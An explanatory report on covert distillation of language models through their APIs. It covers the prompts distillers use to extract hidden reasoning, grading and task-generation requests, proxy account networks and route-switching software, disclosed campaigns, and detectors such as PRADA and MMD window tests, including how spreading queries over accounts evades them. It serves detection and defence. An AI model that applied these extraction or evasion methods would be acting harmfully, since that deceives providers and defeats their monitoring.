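# Detecting distillation traffic hidden among ordinary customer requests and proxy account networks

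## What distillation through an API is and what the provider can see

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, sell access through an API (application programming interface). A customer's program sends a request, the model writes a response, and the customer pays for the use. The company that serves the model and keeps the logs is the provider. Any customer can save the responses and, with enough of them, train a student.

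An exchange is one request together with its response. For example, a distiller asks the teacher, "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:05. How long is the journey?" The teacher writes that three hours take the clock to 12:40 and another 25 minutes take it to 13:05, so the journey lasts 3 hours 25 minutes. The distiller stores the question and answer as a pair. During training, the student receives the question and has to predict the teacher's answer piece by piece. After each guess, the training program adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the piece the teacher actually wrote a little more probable. The distiller doesn't need the teacher's own weights for any of this. A single pair teaches the student very little, but thousands of varied pairs teach it a way of working that carries over to new problems. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind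 Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), training on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs raised the score of a small student with 360 million parameters by 10.4 points on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems.

### From small classifiers to language models

The term comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. They wanted to replace a model too expensive to run for many users with a small one that behaves alike. Their small model learned from the large model's whole list of probabilities as well as from the correct label. Shown a picture of a BMW, a good classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far tinier one, and that ratio holds information about which things resemble each other. To make such small numbers count in training,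 they flattened the list with a temperature *T*:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the model's raw score for class *i*, and q_i is the resulting probability. A higher *T* spreads the probability more evenly. On a test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the normal way, made 146. The same small network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities.

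Hinton and his co-authors owned both models, whereas *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied an attacker who could only buy predictions. Commercial services at the time returned a confidence value with each label. For a logistic regression with *d* input features, each value gives one linear equation in the model's *d* + 1 unknown parameters, so *d* + 1 random queries are very likely enough to solve for all of them. The team attacked its own models on Amazon's and BigML's services, as stand-ins for a victim's, and needed between 650 and 4,013 queries to make copies that agreed with the originals on every tested input. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) describes a defence, a monitor that estimates how much of a model its users could already reconstruct, whether they act alone or collude.

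Someone distilling a large language model collects its text to train on, rather than solving equations for its parameters. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) distinguishes this threat from extraction attacks that acquire weights. The paper still described the harvesting of competitors' reasoning as speculation, but a year later providers were publishing accusations against named parties.

### When distillation is illicit

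Most distillation is ordinary engineering. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that OpenAI offers customers distillation tools and that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, also has a publication titled *Adversarial Distillation*, which counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under an open model's permissive licence.

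Illicit distillation, which goes by several names, is covert, large-scale distillation without the permission of the teacher's developer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert, industrial-scale campaigns to extract one model's capabilities and replicate them in another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses "adversarial distillation" for the systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. CNAS reserves the same phrase for work that benefits a foreign adversary, a definition that suits a paper about sanctions but is little help in detecting distillation from logs. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, distinguish illicit distillation by intent.

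Distillation without permission is hard to detect under any of these definitions, because the training step happens on the distiller's computers and is the same with or without permission. The provider's log doesn't record permission or intent either.

Providers object to illicit distillation because a rival gets the benefit of their research cheaply, and because the student model can acquire dangerous skills without the teacher's safeguards. How much capability the student gains is disputed. Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions against the companies involved, concede that outside data can interact unpredictably with a developer's own training and does not always improve the result. CNAS says that measuring the effect directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and that outsiders have none of what they would need to do this. The American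 developers also face a charge of hypocrisy because they are themselves accused of training on other people's data without permission, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes alongside their complaints.

### What distillers ask for

The simplest data to collect is answers to imitate, as in the train example. The distiller chooses which skill to copy by choosing the questions, and might send a few hundred thousand programming problems to train a coding model.

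Distillers also target reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer. Many providers hide traces or show only a summary, since they can contain steps that the answer leaves out. Distillers therefore try to obtain the reasoning through prompts. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. The Frontier Model Forum describes a variant in which the distiller submits a piece of reasoning and asks the model to criticise and improve it.

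The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic calling these transcripts the most valuable kind of data for a distiller. The evidence for a large advantage is mixed. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment on coding and defensive security tasks with students that began from the same pretrained model. Some students saw the teacher's exact traces, while others saw only what a normal user sees: final responses, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the students with the exact traces usually did better after a first round of training. After further training, they kept their lead only with the largest amount of compute OpenAI tried, and the other students did better with less compute.

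Graded answers are used in reinforcement learning, in which a student attempts a problem and the training program uses a score to decide whether to make such attempts more likely. Sums are easy to check, but CNAS notes that it takes a very capable judge to tell whether an entire codebase has been translated into another programming language without breaking anything, so the distiller sends the student's attempts to the teacher with a grading rubric. Anthropic found such grading requests in the DeepSeek traffic. A related method collects ranked pairs of responses, from which a student can learn which of two answers people or models prefer.

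Reinforcement learning also needs a supply of new problems, so distillers ask the teacher model to write them. Anthropic says one goal is to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks. According to CNAS, distillers also use the teacher to clean existing training data by filtering out duplicates and subtle errors. In a February 2026 letter to a US House committee, quoted by Computer Weekly, OpenAI said that Chinese developers had moved beyond extracting reasoning to pipelines that combine several of these uses.

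A detector that looks for long runs of exam questions would miss much of this traffic. A grading request contains another model's answer, and a request for new tasks may contain no problem. Ordinary customers also send each type of request. For example, a shop checking its own customer-service bot's replies sends marking schemes, and a schoolteacher asks for exercises. The Frontier Model Forum gives the same warning about every method it lists.

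### The detection problem

Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it saw repeatedly, which instructs the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights from real data, with complete reasoning. A consultancy might send the same prompt for ordinary work. It became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. The evidence is therefore in the pattern across many requests, which distillers obscure by spreading them over many accounts. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind three campaigns, and at least one network also mixed in requests from unrelated customers.

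Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, describes the detection task in the hard case, where account and network records no longer link the accounts. A provider watches a set of accounts for a week. An unknown few belong to a campaign, and each of them sends about as many requests as an ordinary user. The provider can read the requests and compare them with those from past weeks. It wants a test that raises an alarm in weeks with a campaign and in at most 1% of weeks without one. After an alarm, the test should also produce a short list of accounts for review.

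Distillation accounts are hard to identify reliably because they can be a tiny share of all accounts. Suppose 50 of a provider's 100,000 accounts (0.05%) belong to a distillation campaign. A detector that catches all 50 and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless accounts would also flag about 100 real customers, who would make up about two-thirds of the flagged accounts.

The other obstacle is benign coordination, which is similarity between accounts that are unrelated or have a legitimate reason to look alike. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. Khilar argues that a provider can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group of the same week, so the provider would have to know its ordinary traffic at least as well as it knows its attackers.

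### Four kinds of evidence, four levels of judgement

Account records show who claims to be the customer: name, email address, payment method, and age of the account and its API keys, the credentials that let programs use the account. Network and device metadata show where a request comes from and what machine sent it, with details such as the IP address and whether it belongs to a company or a home. Content is the text of requests and responses. For timing, Khilar's work needs only two timestamps per request, when it arrives and when its response ends.

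Other sources group the signals slightly differently. CNAS uses prompt, identity, network and behavioural signals. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch prompts, accounts, networks and behaviours. "Behaviour" in these lists includes high volume, templates that recur across accounts and a sudden switch to a newly released model. Analysts identify most of these from content and timing.

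A distiller can falsify some kinds of evidence more easily than others. It can hide its identity behind bought credentials and its origin behind rented servers or home connections. It can also disguise the text of a request, but it still has to send the text in a form the model can use. It can delay requests, which slows it down, but the provider can still see when each one arrives.

A provider also has this evidence only for requests that it serves itself. CNAS explains that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share inputs and outputs with the model's developer. If a campaign spreads its requests over several such routes, each company sees only some of them.

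Any of this evidence can support a judgement at four levels.

| Level | What the provider judges | A suspicious sign | A harmless case that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | One exchange | A demand for the model's hidden reasoning | A pupil who wants to see the working |
| Account | Everything one account sends | Thousands of grading requests | A firm testing its own chatbot |
| Group of accounts | Several accounts together | One payment card, or one narrow topic, across many accounts | A class with the same homework |
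| Whole traffic | All requests from a chosen set of accounts in a period, as one batch (a traffic window) | A shift towards topics useful for training | Exam season |

Weak signs add up when a provider pools requests from many accounts. Suppose 2% of ordinary requests concern competition maths. An account that sends 40 requests should then send 0.8 of them on that subject, so sending two is unremarkable. But a thousand such accounts send 2,000 where the provider expects 800, and if users chose their topics independently, chance would typically move the total by only about 28 either way. Benign coordination means their choices are not independent, so the real margin is wider. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) builds on this idea by testing whether a window of individually plausible queries, taken as a whole, departs from normal traffic. An alarm about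 a window doesn't identify the accounts responsible, so the provider still has to find them.

### Control, training use and identity

Public accounts of distillation campaigns tend to conflate three questions: whether one operator controls the accounts, whether anyone trains a model on the outputs, and who is behind the campaign. Even a correct alarm can leave some of these questions open.

Shared payment cards, devices or request patterns can indicate that the same party controls several accounts, but they don't establish what the accounts are for. Khilar writes that "timing shows that accounts share machinery, not why." Because a legitimate company that spreads its work over several keys looks like a distillation campaign, the paper's experiments include one that uses ten. A proxy service, which resells access by forwarding its customers' requests through accounts it controls, presents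 the same problem, since many of its customers may only want help with their code.

The provider cannot observe training, which happens after the responses leave its systems. The content of requests gives indirect evidence of it, such as enormous volume on a few subjects that suit a training set, but customers who evaluate a model behave in much the same way. When Khilar simulated harmless groups working through the GSM8K test questions from three or ten accounts, the content detector fired in 79 to 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. Better evidence can come from outside the logs, as when Anthropic compared the timing of requests from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, with the company's public product roadmap.

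A provider needs separate evidence to identify who is behind a campaign. Anthropic says it attributed the three campaigns it identified using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at the developer Moonshot AI. A provider can also identify some of the people involved without establishing that everyone worked together. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI attributed a core cluster of a July 2026 campaign to individuals associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether all the operators belonged to a single actor.

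The providers publish such conclusions without the underlying logs and say little about their detection methods, so outsiders mostly have to take the attributions on trust. The evidence a provider needs depends on what it wants to do. It can close an account opened with false details without knowing how the responses were used. To accuse a named company of training on them, it needs evidence that the training happened and that the company was involved.

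## How distillation requests reach the provider through proxy account networks

A laboratory in Beijing cannot open an account with Anthropic, which sells no commercial access to Claude in China. In September 2025 the company extended the ban to any business majority-owned by companies based there, wherever the business operates. Qian, in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes the trade that has developed in response to such bans. The trade centres on proxy services, which Chinese developers call transfer stations.

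### The path of a request

Suppose the laboratory wants Claude's answers to a set of programming problems. Its program sends each problem to a proxy service's server outside China. Software called a dispatcher picks an account from the pool and forwards the problem with that account's API key. Claude answers, Anthropic charges the account, and the answer returns through the server to the laboratory. The laboratory pays the proxy service in yuan through an ordinary Chinese payment app.

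Anthropic logs the address of the proxy's server instead of the laboratory's. The proxy may send the laboratory's next problem through a different account, and the next request on the first account may come from a student in another city.

The security firm Team Cymru first confirmed 10,867 of these relay servers and later counted over 80,000, on 457 networks (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans*). A provider that blocked a few hosting companies would probably miss most of them. The researchers could not confirm that anyone used the servers for distillation.

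In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI list cloud platforms and aggregators as other routes for distillation requests. A cloud platform itself keeps the log. An aggregator offers many developers' models through one interface and, according to the agencies, automatically obscures data about the user. The advisory also describes companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, so that several people look like one heavy user.

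Many aggregators are legitimate businesses. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from what it calls shadow APIs, which sell access on their own credentials, don't document their route to the model and serve regions that the developer has closed. A legitimate aggregator publishes its route and is normally run by a registered company. A developer can check these details from documents, but in its logs both kinds of business can appear as a customer whose requests come from many people.

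### Demand and prices

Many people who use proxy services just want a better coding assistant. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Qian says the users also include students, hobbyists and firms that build the model into their own products. She also notes that Singapore, which has fewer people than New York City, led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, which would make sense if many Chinese users connect through servers there.

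Zhang and colleagues found the same demand in published research. In papers from two leading AI conferences, they identified 92 projects whose code called a language model's API, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. After searching public code for the same addresses, they had found 17 such services in 187 papers. Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four have since closed.

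Price also matters. Model developers bill by the token, a fragment of a word, and Qian reports that a proxy service usually charges one yuan for tokens that officially cost a dollar, a discount of 70 to 90%. A reseller that paid full price for its supply would lose money on every request, so it must have another source of income. Qian draws on public discussions among Chinese developers to identify that source.

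Proxy operators can get access cheaply in several ways. A $200 subscription allows far more use than $200 spent on individual requests, so an operator can divide one subscription among several buyers. Other operators resell unused quota or exploit discounts meant for companies and universities. Accounts opened with stolen cards cost the operator almost nothing, though Qian could not establish what share of the pool they make up.

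Operators can also cheat their customers by passing a request to a cheaper model and labelling the answer as Claude's. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model connections at three of the services with a fingerprinting method, which infers a model's identity from its answers to chosen prompts, and 45.83% failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the three services. Some proxy customers' requests therefore never reach the American provider, and a distiller who buys through a proxy risks training on the wrong model's answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillers run elaborate quality checks to detect when a provider has degraded its responses. The same checks would help expose a dishonest proxy.

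A proxy service's last source of income is its logs, which can hold every prompt and response that passes through it. Logs from coding assistants contain real engineering decisions and answers that a human has accepted. Several developers have claimed that cheap access only brings in customers and that the profit comes from the logs. When Qian wrote in May 2026, nobody had verified that operators sold logs systematically. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, names SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, as a buyer whose distillation data included Claude transcripts from outside vendors. In such a case the provider has no distillation request to find, because ordinary users wrote the prompts for their own purposes.

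Payment records provide evidence about the proxy market from outside the providers' logs. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 proxy services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency as well as ordinary money. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, also found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise in the days after an American developer releases a model. Distillers would produce such a rise if they switched quickly to new models, as MiniMax did when Anthropic saw it redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. Ordinary demand could also explain the rise, since the engineers WIRED met were eager to try each new model, and Chainalysis acknowledges that its data cannot confirm the cause.

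### Shared networks and replaceable accounts

A proxy operator makes money by keeping its accounts busy, whether the requests come from a laboratory or a student. Few participants handle every part of the trade. Qian describes merchants who supply accounts, operators who forward requests, and resellers who buy access wholesale and repackage it. Most of them never deal with each other directly. Rival laboratories can use the same accounts without knowing it. When Anthropic investigated a pool of accounts that carried Alibaba's requests, it found that some also forwarded requests from DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi.

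Many people can use a single account. Anthropic examined one account because of a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had spent about an hour on the grant application.

In its February disclosure, Anthropic describes mixing customers as a way to make detection harder. A White House memo of April 2026, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, similarly describes proxy accounts as a way for distillers to evade detection. Qian thinks both misread the market. She argues that the proxy trade exists to serve a broad public, and that laboratories are a small group among its customers. The two views are compatible, since a laboratory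 can benefit from cover it did not create. But if Qian is right about the customers, belonging to a proxy network is only weak evidence that an account is being used for distillation.

At least one laboratory seems to have set up its own proxy service. Anthropic says that MiniMax used a shell company to create a service that sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that the purpose was to collect exchanges for training. The concealed ownership is more suspicious than the product range, which is poor evidence on its own because customers who can buy Chinese models directly don't need a proxy for them.

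Anthropic calls the larger networks "hydra clusters". They spread traffic across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, with no single point of failure. Banning one account in a network of 20,000 barely reduces its capacity, and the dispatcher sends the next request through another account. Even when Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Qian estimates that suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours of a ban.

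The NSA, CISA and FBI report that some distillers use software that switches routes as well as accounts. When one route stops working, the software moves to another, for example from the developer's API to a cloud platform. The developer may then see the requests stop and conclude that its block worked, while another company starts receiving them. The agencies therefore advise developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare their records.

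A campaign can also split its requests between model providers. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) first tried to collect cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, found its safeguards too strong and turned to another American company's leading model. Zhipu then used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's responses. The other company would therefore have seen the security problems and their solutions, while Anthropic received mostly grading requests.

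### The disclosed campaigns

Most public figures on the size of distillation campaigns come from Anthropic. In its first large disclosure, in February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google reported a smaller campaign against Gemini the same month. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) puts that campaign at 100,000 queries.

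Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba followed in June. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* gives the figures from a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the campaign targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, the planning a model does when it works through a long task with tools. The September report added several campaigns and a much larger total for Alibaba.

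In the table, the last column divides the exchanges by the number of accounts and the number of days, wherever the source gives both.

| Campaign | Source | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Anthropic, February 2026 | Not given | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | – |
| Campaign against Gemini | Uren | Not given | Not given | 100,000 | – |
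| Alibaba, June letter | Euronext | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | About 26 |
| Alibaba, later total | Anthropic, September 2026 | May to July 2026 | No total given | Over 151 million | – |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Anthropic, September 2026 | One day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Moonshot, total | Anthropic, September 2026 | May to July 2026 | No total given | Over 23 million | – |
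| Moonshot, relay of its customers' requests | Anthropic, September 2026 | Ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, September 2026 | 14 days in July 2026 | Not given | Over 12.1 million | – |
| Zhipu, total | Anthropic, September 2026 | 17 days in June and July 2026 | No total given | Over 3.4 million | – |
| Zhipu, cleaning of reasoning traces | Anthropic, September 2026 | Ten days in June 2026 | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
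| Xiaomi | Anthropic, September 2026 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |

The rows are hard to compare over time. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July is about 80 times the figure in the February disclosure. DeepSeek may have distilled far more, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising DeepSeek's requests, or both.

Anthropic has not explained why its two totals for Alibaba differ so much. The periods overlap from 1 May to 5 June. If both counts are complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks from 6 June to 31 July, even if all 28.8 million exchanges from the letter fell within the overlap. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with an average of 640,000 a day in the period of the letter. The reported peak of nearly 3 million a day makes such growth possible, so the campaign may have expanded after Anthropic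 wrote to the senators. Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba once it knew what to look for. The account figures don't explain the difference, because Anthropic reported almost 25,000 accounts in the letter, but in September it described a first pool of nearly 5,000 and gave no size for the second.

### Requests per account and volume limits

Flagging accounts that send too many requests would catch some of these campaigns, but a threshold low enough to catch the others would also flag ordinary customers. A threshold of 500 requests a day would have caught the average Alibaba account at the campaign's peak and missed the average account in every other row. A threshold of 100 would have caught Zhipu's accounts too. Xiaomi's accounts sent about 13 requests a day. One programmer can pass a threshold that low in a single task, because a coding assistant typically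 sends a new request each time it reads a file or runs a test. Moonshot's accounts sent about 40 relayed requests each in a week.

An active account probably sent more requests per day than these averages suggest, because the calculation treats every account as active for the whole period, while campaigns replace accounts as they go. The June letter's figures come to about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days. At the peak rate of 860 a day, an account would reach that total in less than a day and a half. Alibaba's accounts may have spread their exchanges over six weeks, or sent them all within a day or two before Anthropic banned them. A volume threshold would catch only the second pattern, and the published figures don't show which was more common. The counts also exclude any requests that other customers sent through the same accounts.

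The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for subscriptions with use out of proportion to their price, new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large company. These volume checks are suited to detecting shared subscriptions and heavy traffic like Alibaba's, but an account that sends six requests a day would pass all of them.

Adding up the volume of linked accounts doesn't separate distillers from other customers either. One studio in the September report ran a network of deceptive dating apps and reached Claude through Chinese proxy networks. Its artificial personas produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day, while Moonshot's relay sent about 30,000. A provider that ranked groups by volume would have investigated the dating apps first and found serious abuse but no distillation.

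A volume limit can still make distillation more expensive. Sending 3 million requests a day takes about 3,500 accounts at 860 requests each, but it would take 30,000 with a limit of 100 per account and 300,000 with a limit of 10. The distiller has to pay for every additional account, and each one leaves registration and payment records that the provider can compare with those of other accounts. Limits this low would also restrict honest customers, so a provider can apply them widely only if it can exempt the customers it trusts.

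### Denials and disputed attributions

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies in the American advisory answered requests for comment.

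The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander". The fullest official answer is *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry says the Americans have no evidence and apply a double standard, because many US companies have distilled Chinese models, but it offers no evidence that they have. CSET observes that the statement rejects the accusation while also calling distillation widespread in both countries.

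NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* relays a report that Chinese authorities have opened investigations into both companies over the routing of sensitive user queries to Claude. These investigations don't confirm Anthropic's findings, and they appear to concern where users' data went rather than what anyone trained on it.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, to build Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that several AI experts called the charge political or reckless and complained that officials had given no justification. They also argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, which is relevant to whether distillation is theft but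 not to whether it took place.

A Moonshot employee replied that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. The timing is a good argument against the claim that K3 as a whole came from Fable. It is a weaker argument against the claim that Moonshot used some Fable data, since a developer can add distilled data in a short round of fine-tuning after the main training. The NSA, CISA and FBI later repeated that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data for K3. Anthropic's case study of Moonshot, published the same month, mentions Opus but not Fable.

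The advisory's dates also conflict with some models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and it dates R1 to early 2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may only have misdated the activity, but the mistake is still a reason for caution about their detailed lists of which company distilled which model.

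Anthropic has its own interests here, since it has long supported controls on chip exports to China and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them. Some of its September findings are specific enough that outsiders could have tested them. For instance, if Moonshot was serving Claude's answers as Kimi's, a fingerprinting test like the one Zhang and colleagues ran might have exposed it at the time.

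Shared accounts make it harder to check how many exchanges came from each laboratory. When Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi send requests through the same proxy account, its registration and payment details can't show which company sent a given request. Anthropic must have attributed these requests by their content or by technical traces in them, and it has not published how often that method identifies the wrong company.

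## What a single request, account or batch of traffic can show

Anthropic's example of a data-analyst prompt looks harmless on its own and is suspicious only when repeated. Anthropic names three hallmarks of a distillation campaign: massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that matches what is most valuable for training a model. The first two are visible only across many requests. A reviewer can judge the third from a single request, but many ordinary customers want the same content.

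Volume and repetition have ordinary explanations too. A company choosing between models runs the same few thousand test questions through each, and it may take those questions from the same public collections that distillers use. A retailer sorting 200,000 product reviews into praise and complaints sends 200,000 requests that differ only in the review. A software firm asks for thousands of invented patient records to test a hospital database without using real ones. An app that improves CVs puts the same long instruction before every user's text, so requests from thousands of unrelated users begin with identical words.

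A single request can reveal distillation when the distiller keeps reusing the same wording. Anthropic found that Alibaba's software inserted a fixed prompt into every request. The prompt made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before it answered. Once analysts know such a prompt, they can use a text search to find every request that contains it, whichever account sent it. But someone has to notice the prompt first, and the distiller can change it. Another laboratory sent over 12,000 trial requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory based a larger campaign on the techniques that worked. A filter for known wording therefore needs constant updating, and it doesn't catch a distiller who only wants ordinary answers to programming questions.

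### Judging an account by the spacing of its queries

Researchers first tried to solve this problem by examining everything one account sends. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced a detector for accounts that try to copy an image classifier. The detector measures how far apart an account's images are from each other, and doesn't model what a suspicious image looks like.

Each time the account submits an image, PRADA finds the most similar earlier image that the classifier put in the same class, and records the distance between the two. (To save time, it searches only a selection of the earlier images.) Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and checks whether the rest follow a bell curve, using the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

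W = (Σ a_i x_(i))² / Σ (x_i − x̄)²

Here x_(i) is the *i*-th smallest distance, x̄ is the average distance, and the constants a_i depend on how a sample from a bell curve would be spaced. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means the distances fit a bell curve poorly. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold.

This worked because the attackers of the time had few real images, so they made more by altering each one by a fixed amount, in a direction chosen to teach the copy as much as possible. The distances between the altered images and their originals therefore clustered around a few values. On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA caught two such attacks after 120 to 140 queries, of which the first 100 were real images. It raised no false alarms on batches of 50 harmless queries to that classifier.

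A traffic-sign classifier was harder to protect. One attack changed its images in such large steps that the distances between them resembled those of ordinary queries, and PRADA missed it until the team raised the threshold. The higher threshold caused many false alarms for a simulated self-driving car. A car approaching a sign sends a run of nearly identical pictures and then switches to a different sign, so its distances don't follow a bell curve either.

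Later attacks avoided the telltale spacing. *ES Attack* (2020) generated images from random noise, and PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 checked. *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA insensitive to attacks that send real images from an unrelated collection, such as pictures of clothes sent to a digit classifier. People who distil language models can also get real questions in bulk, so they don't need to make them through small alterations. Liu, Guo and Dong applied PRADA to text in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. PRADA raised alarms on 51.6% of harmless users' query streams and 49.0% of attackers', so its alarms did not help tell the two apart.

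Even where the spacing is visible, an attacker can hide it by splitting the queries between accounts, as Juuti and colleagues acknowledge. One of their attacks on the digit classifier used 1,600 queries. If these had been spread evenly over 16 accounts, each would have sent 100, too few for PRADA to run a test. With more queries per account the test would run, but many altered images would reach a different account from their originals, so neither account's record would show the fixed distance between them. An attacker hiding within one account would need many more queries, because the team estimated that this takes at least three to ten times as many dummy queries as useful ones.

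The same weakness appears with language models. Khilar used a public log of chatbot conversations to simulate campaigns of 50 accounts, each with an ordinary volume of traffic. Tests that judged accounts one at a time caught the campaigns in at most 1% of weeks.

### Comparing a traffic window with ordinary traffic

A provider can avoid this weakness by pooling requests before testing them. Liu and colleagues test a whole traffic window at once, so the number of accounts the requests came from doesn't affect the result.

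The test begins with a sentence encoder, a small language model that turns each query into a list of numbers called an embedding. Queries with similar meanings get similar embeddings. As a reference, the provider also encodes a large collection of past queries that it believes to be harmless.

It then compares the window with a batch of the same size from the reference, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

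MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The function k gives the similarity of two queries, from nearly 0 for very different embeddings to 1 for identical ones. The first average is over pairs of queries within the window, the second over pairs within the reference batch, and the third over pairs with one query from each. If both batches contain the same kind of traffic, queries are about as similar across the batches as within them, and the terms cancel.

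As a simple example, suppose every query is either maths or "everything else", and k is 1 when two queries are on the same subject and 0 otherwise. Maths makes up 2% of ordinary traffic (the reference) and 12% of the window. The average similarity is 0.789 within the window, 0.961 within the reference and 0.865 between the two, so MMD² is 0.789 + 0.961 − 2 × 0.865 = 0.02. If maths also made up 2% of the window, MMD² would be 0.

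To set the threshold, the provider compares 1,000 pairs of harmless batches and takes the score that 95% of the pairs stay below, so it needs no examples of an attack. Such a threshold should flag about 5% of harmless windows, and the researchers measured 5.3% when they compared each new window with a single reference batch. Their standard version averages the scores from 20 reference batches, which removes much of the random variation and lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.3%.

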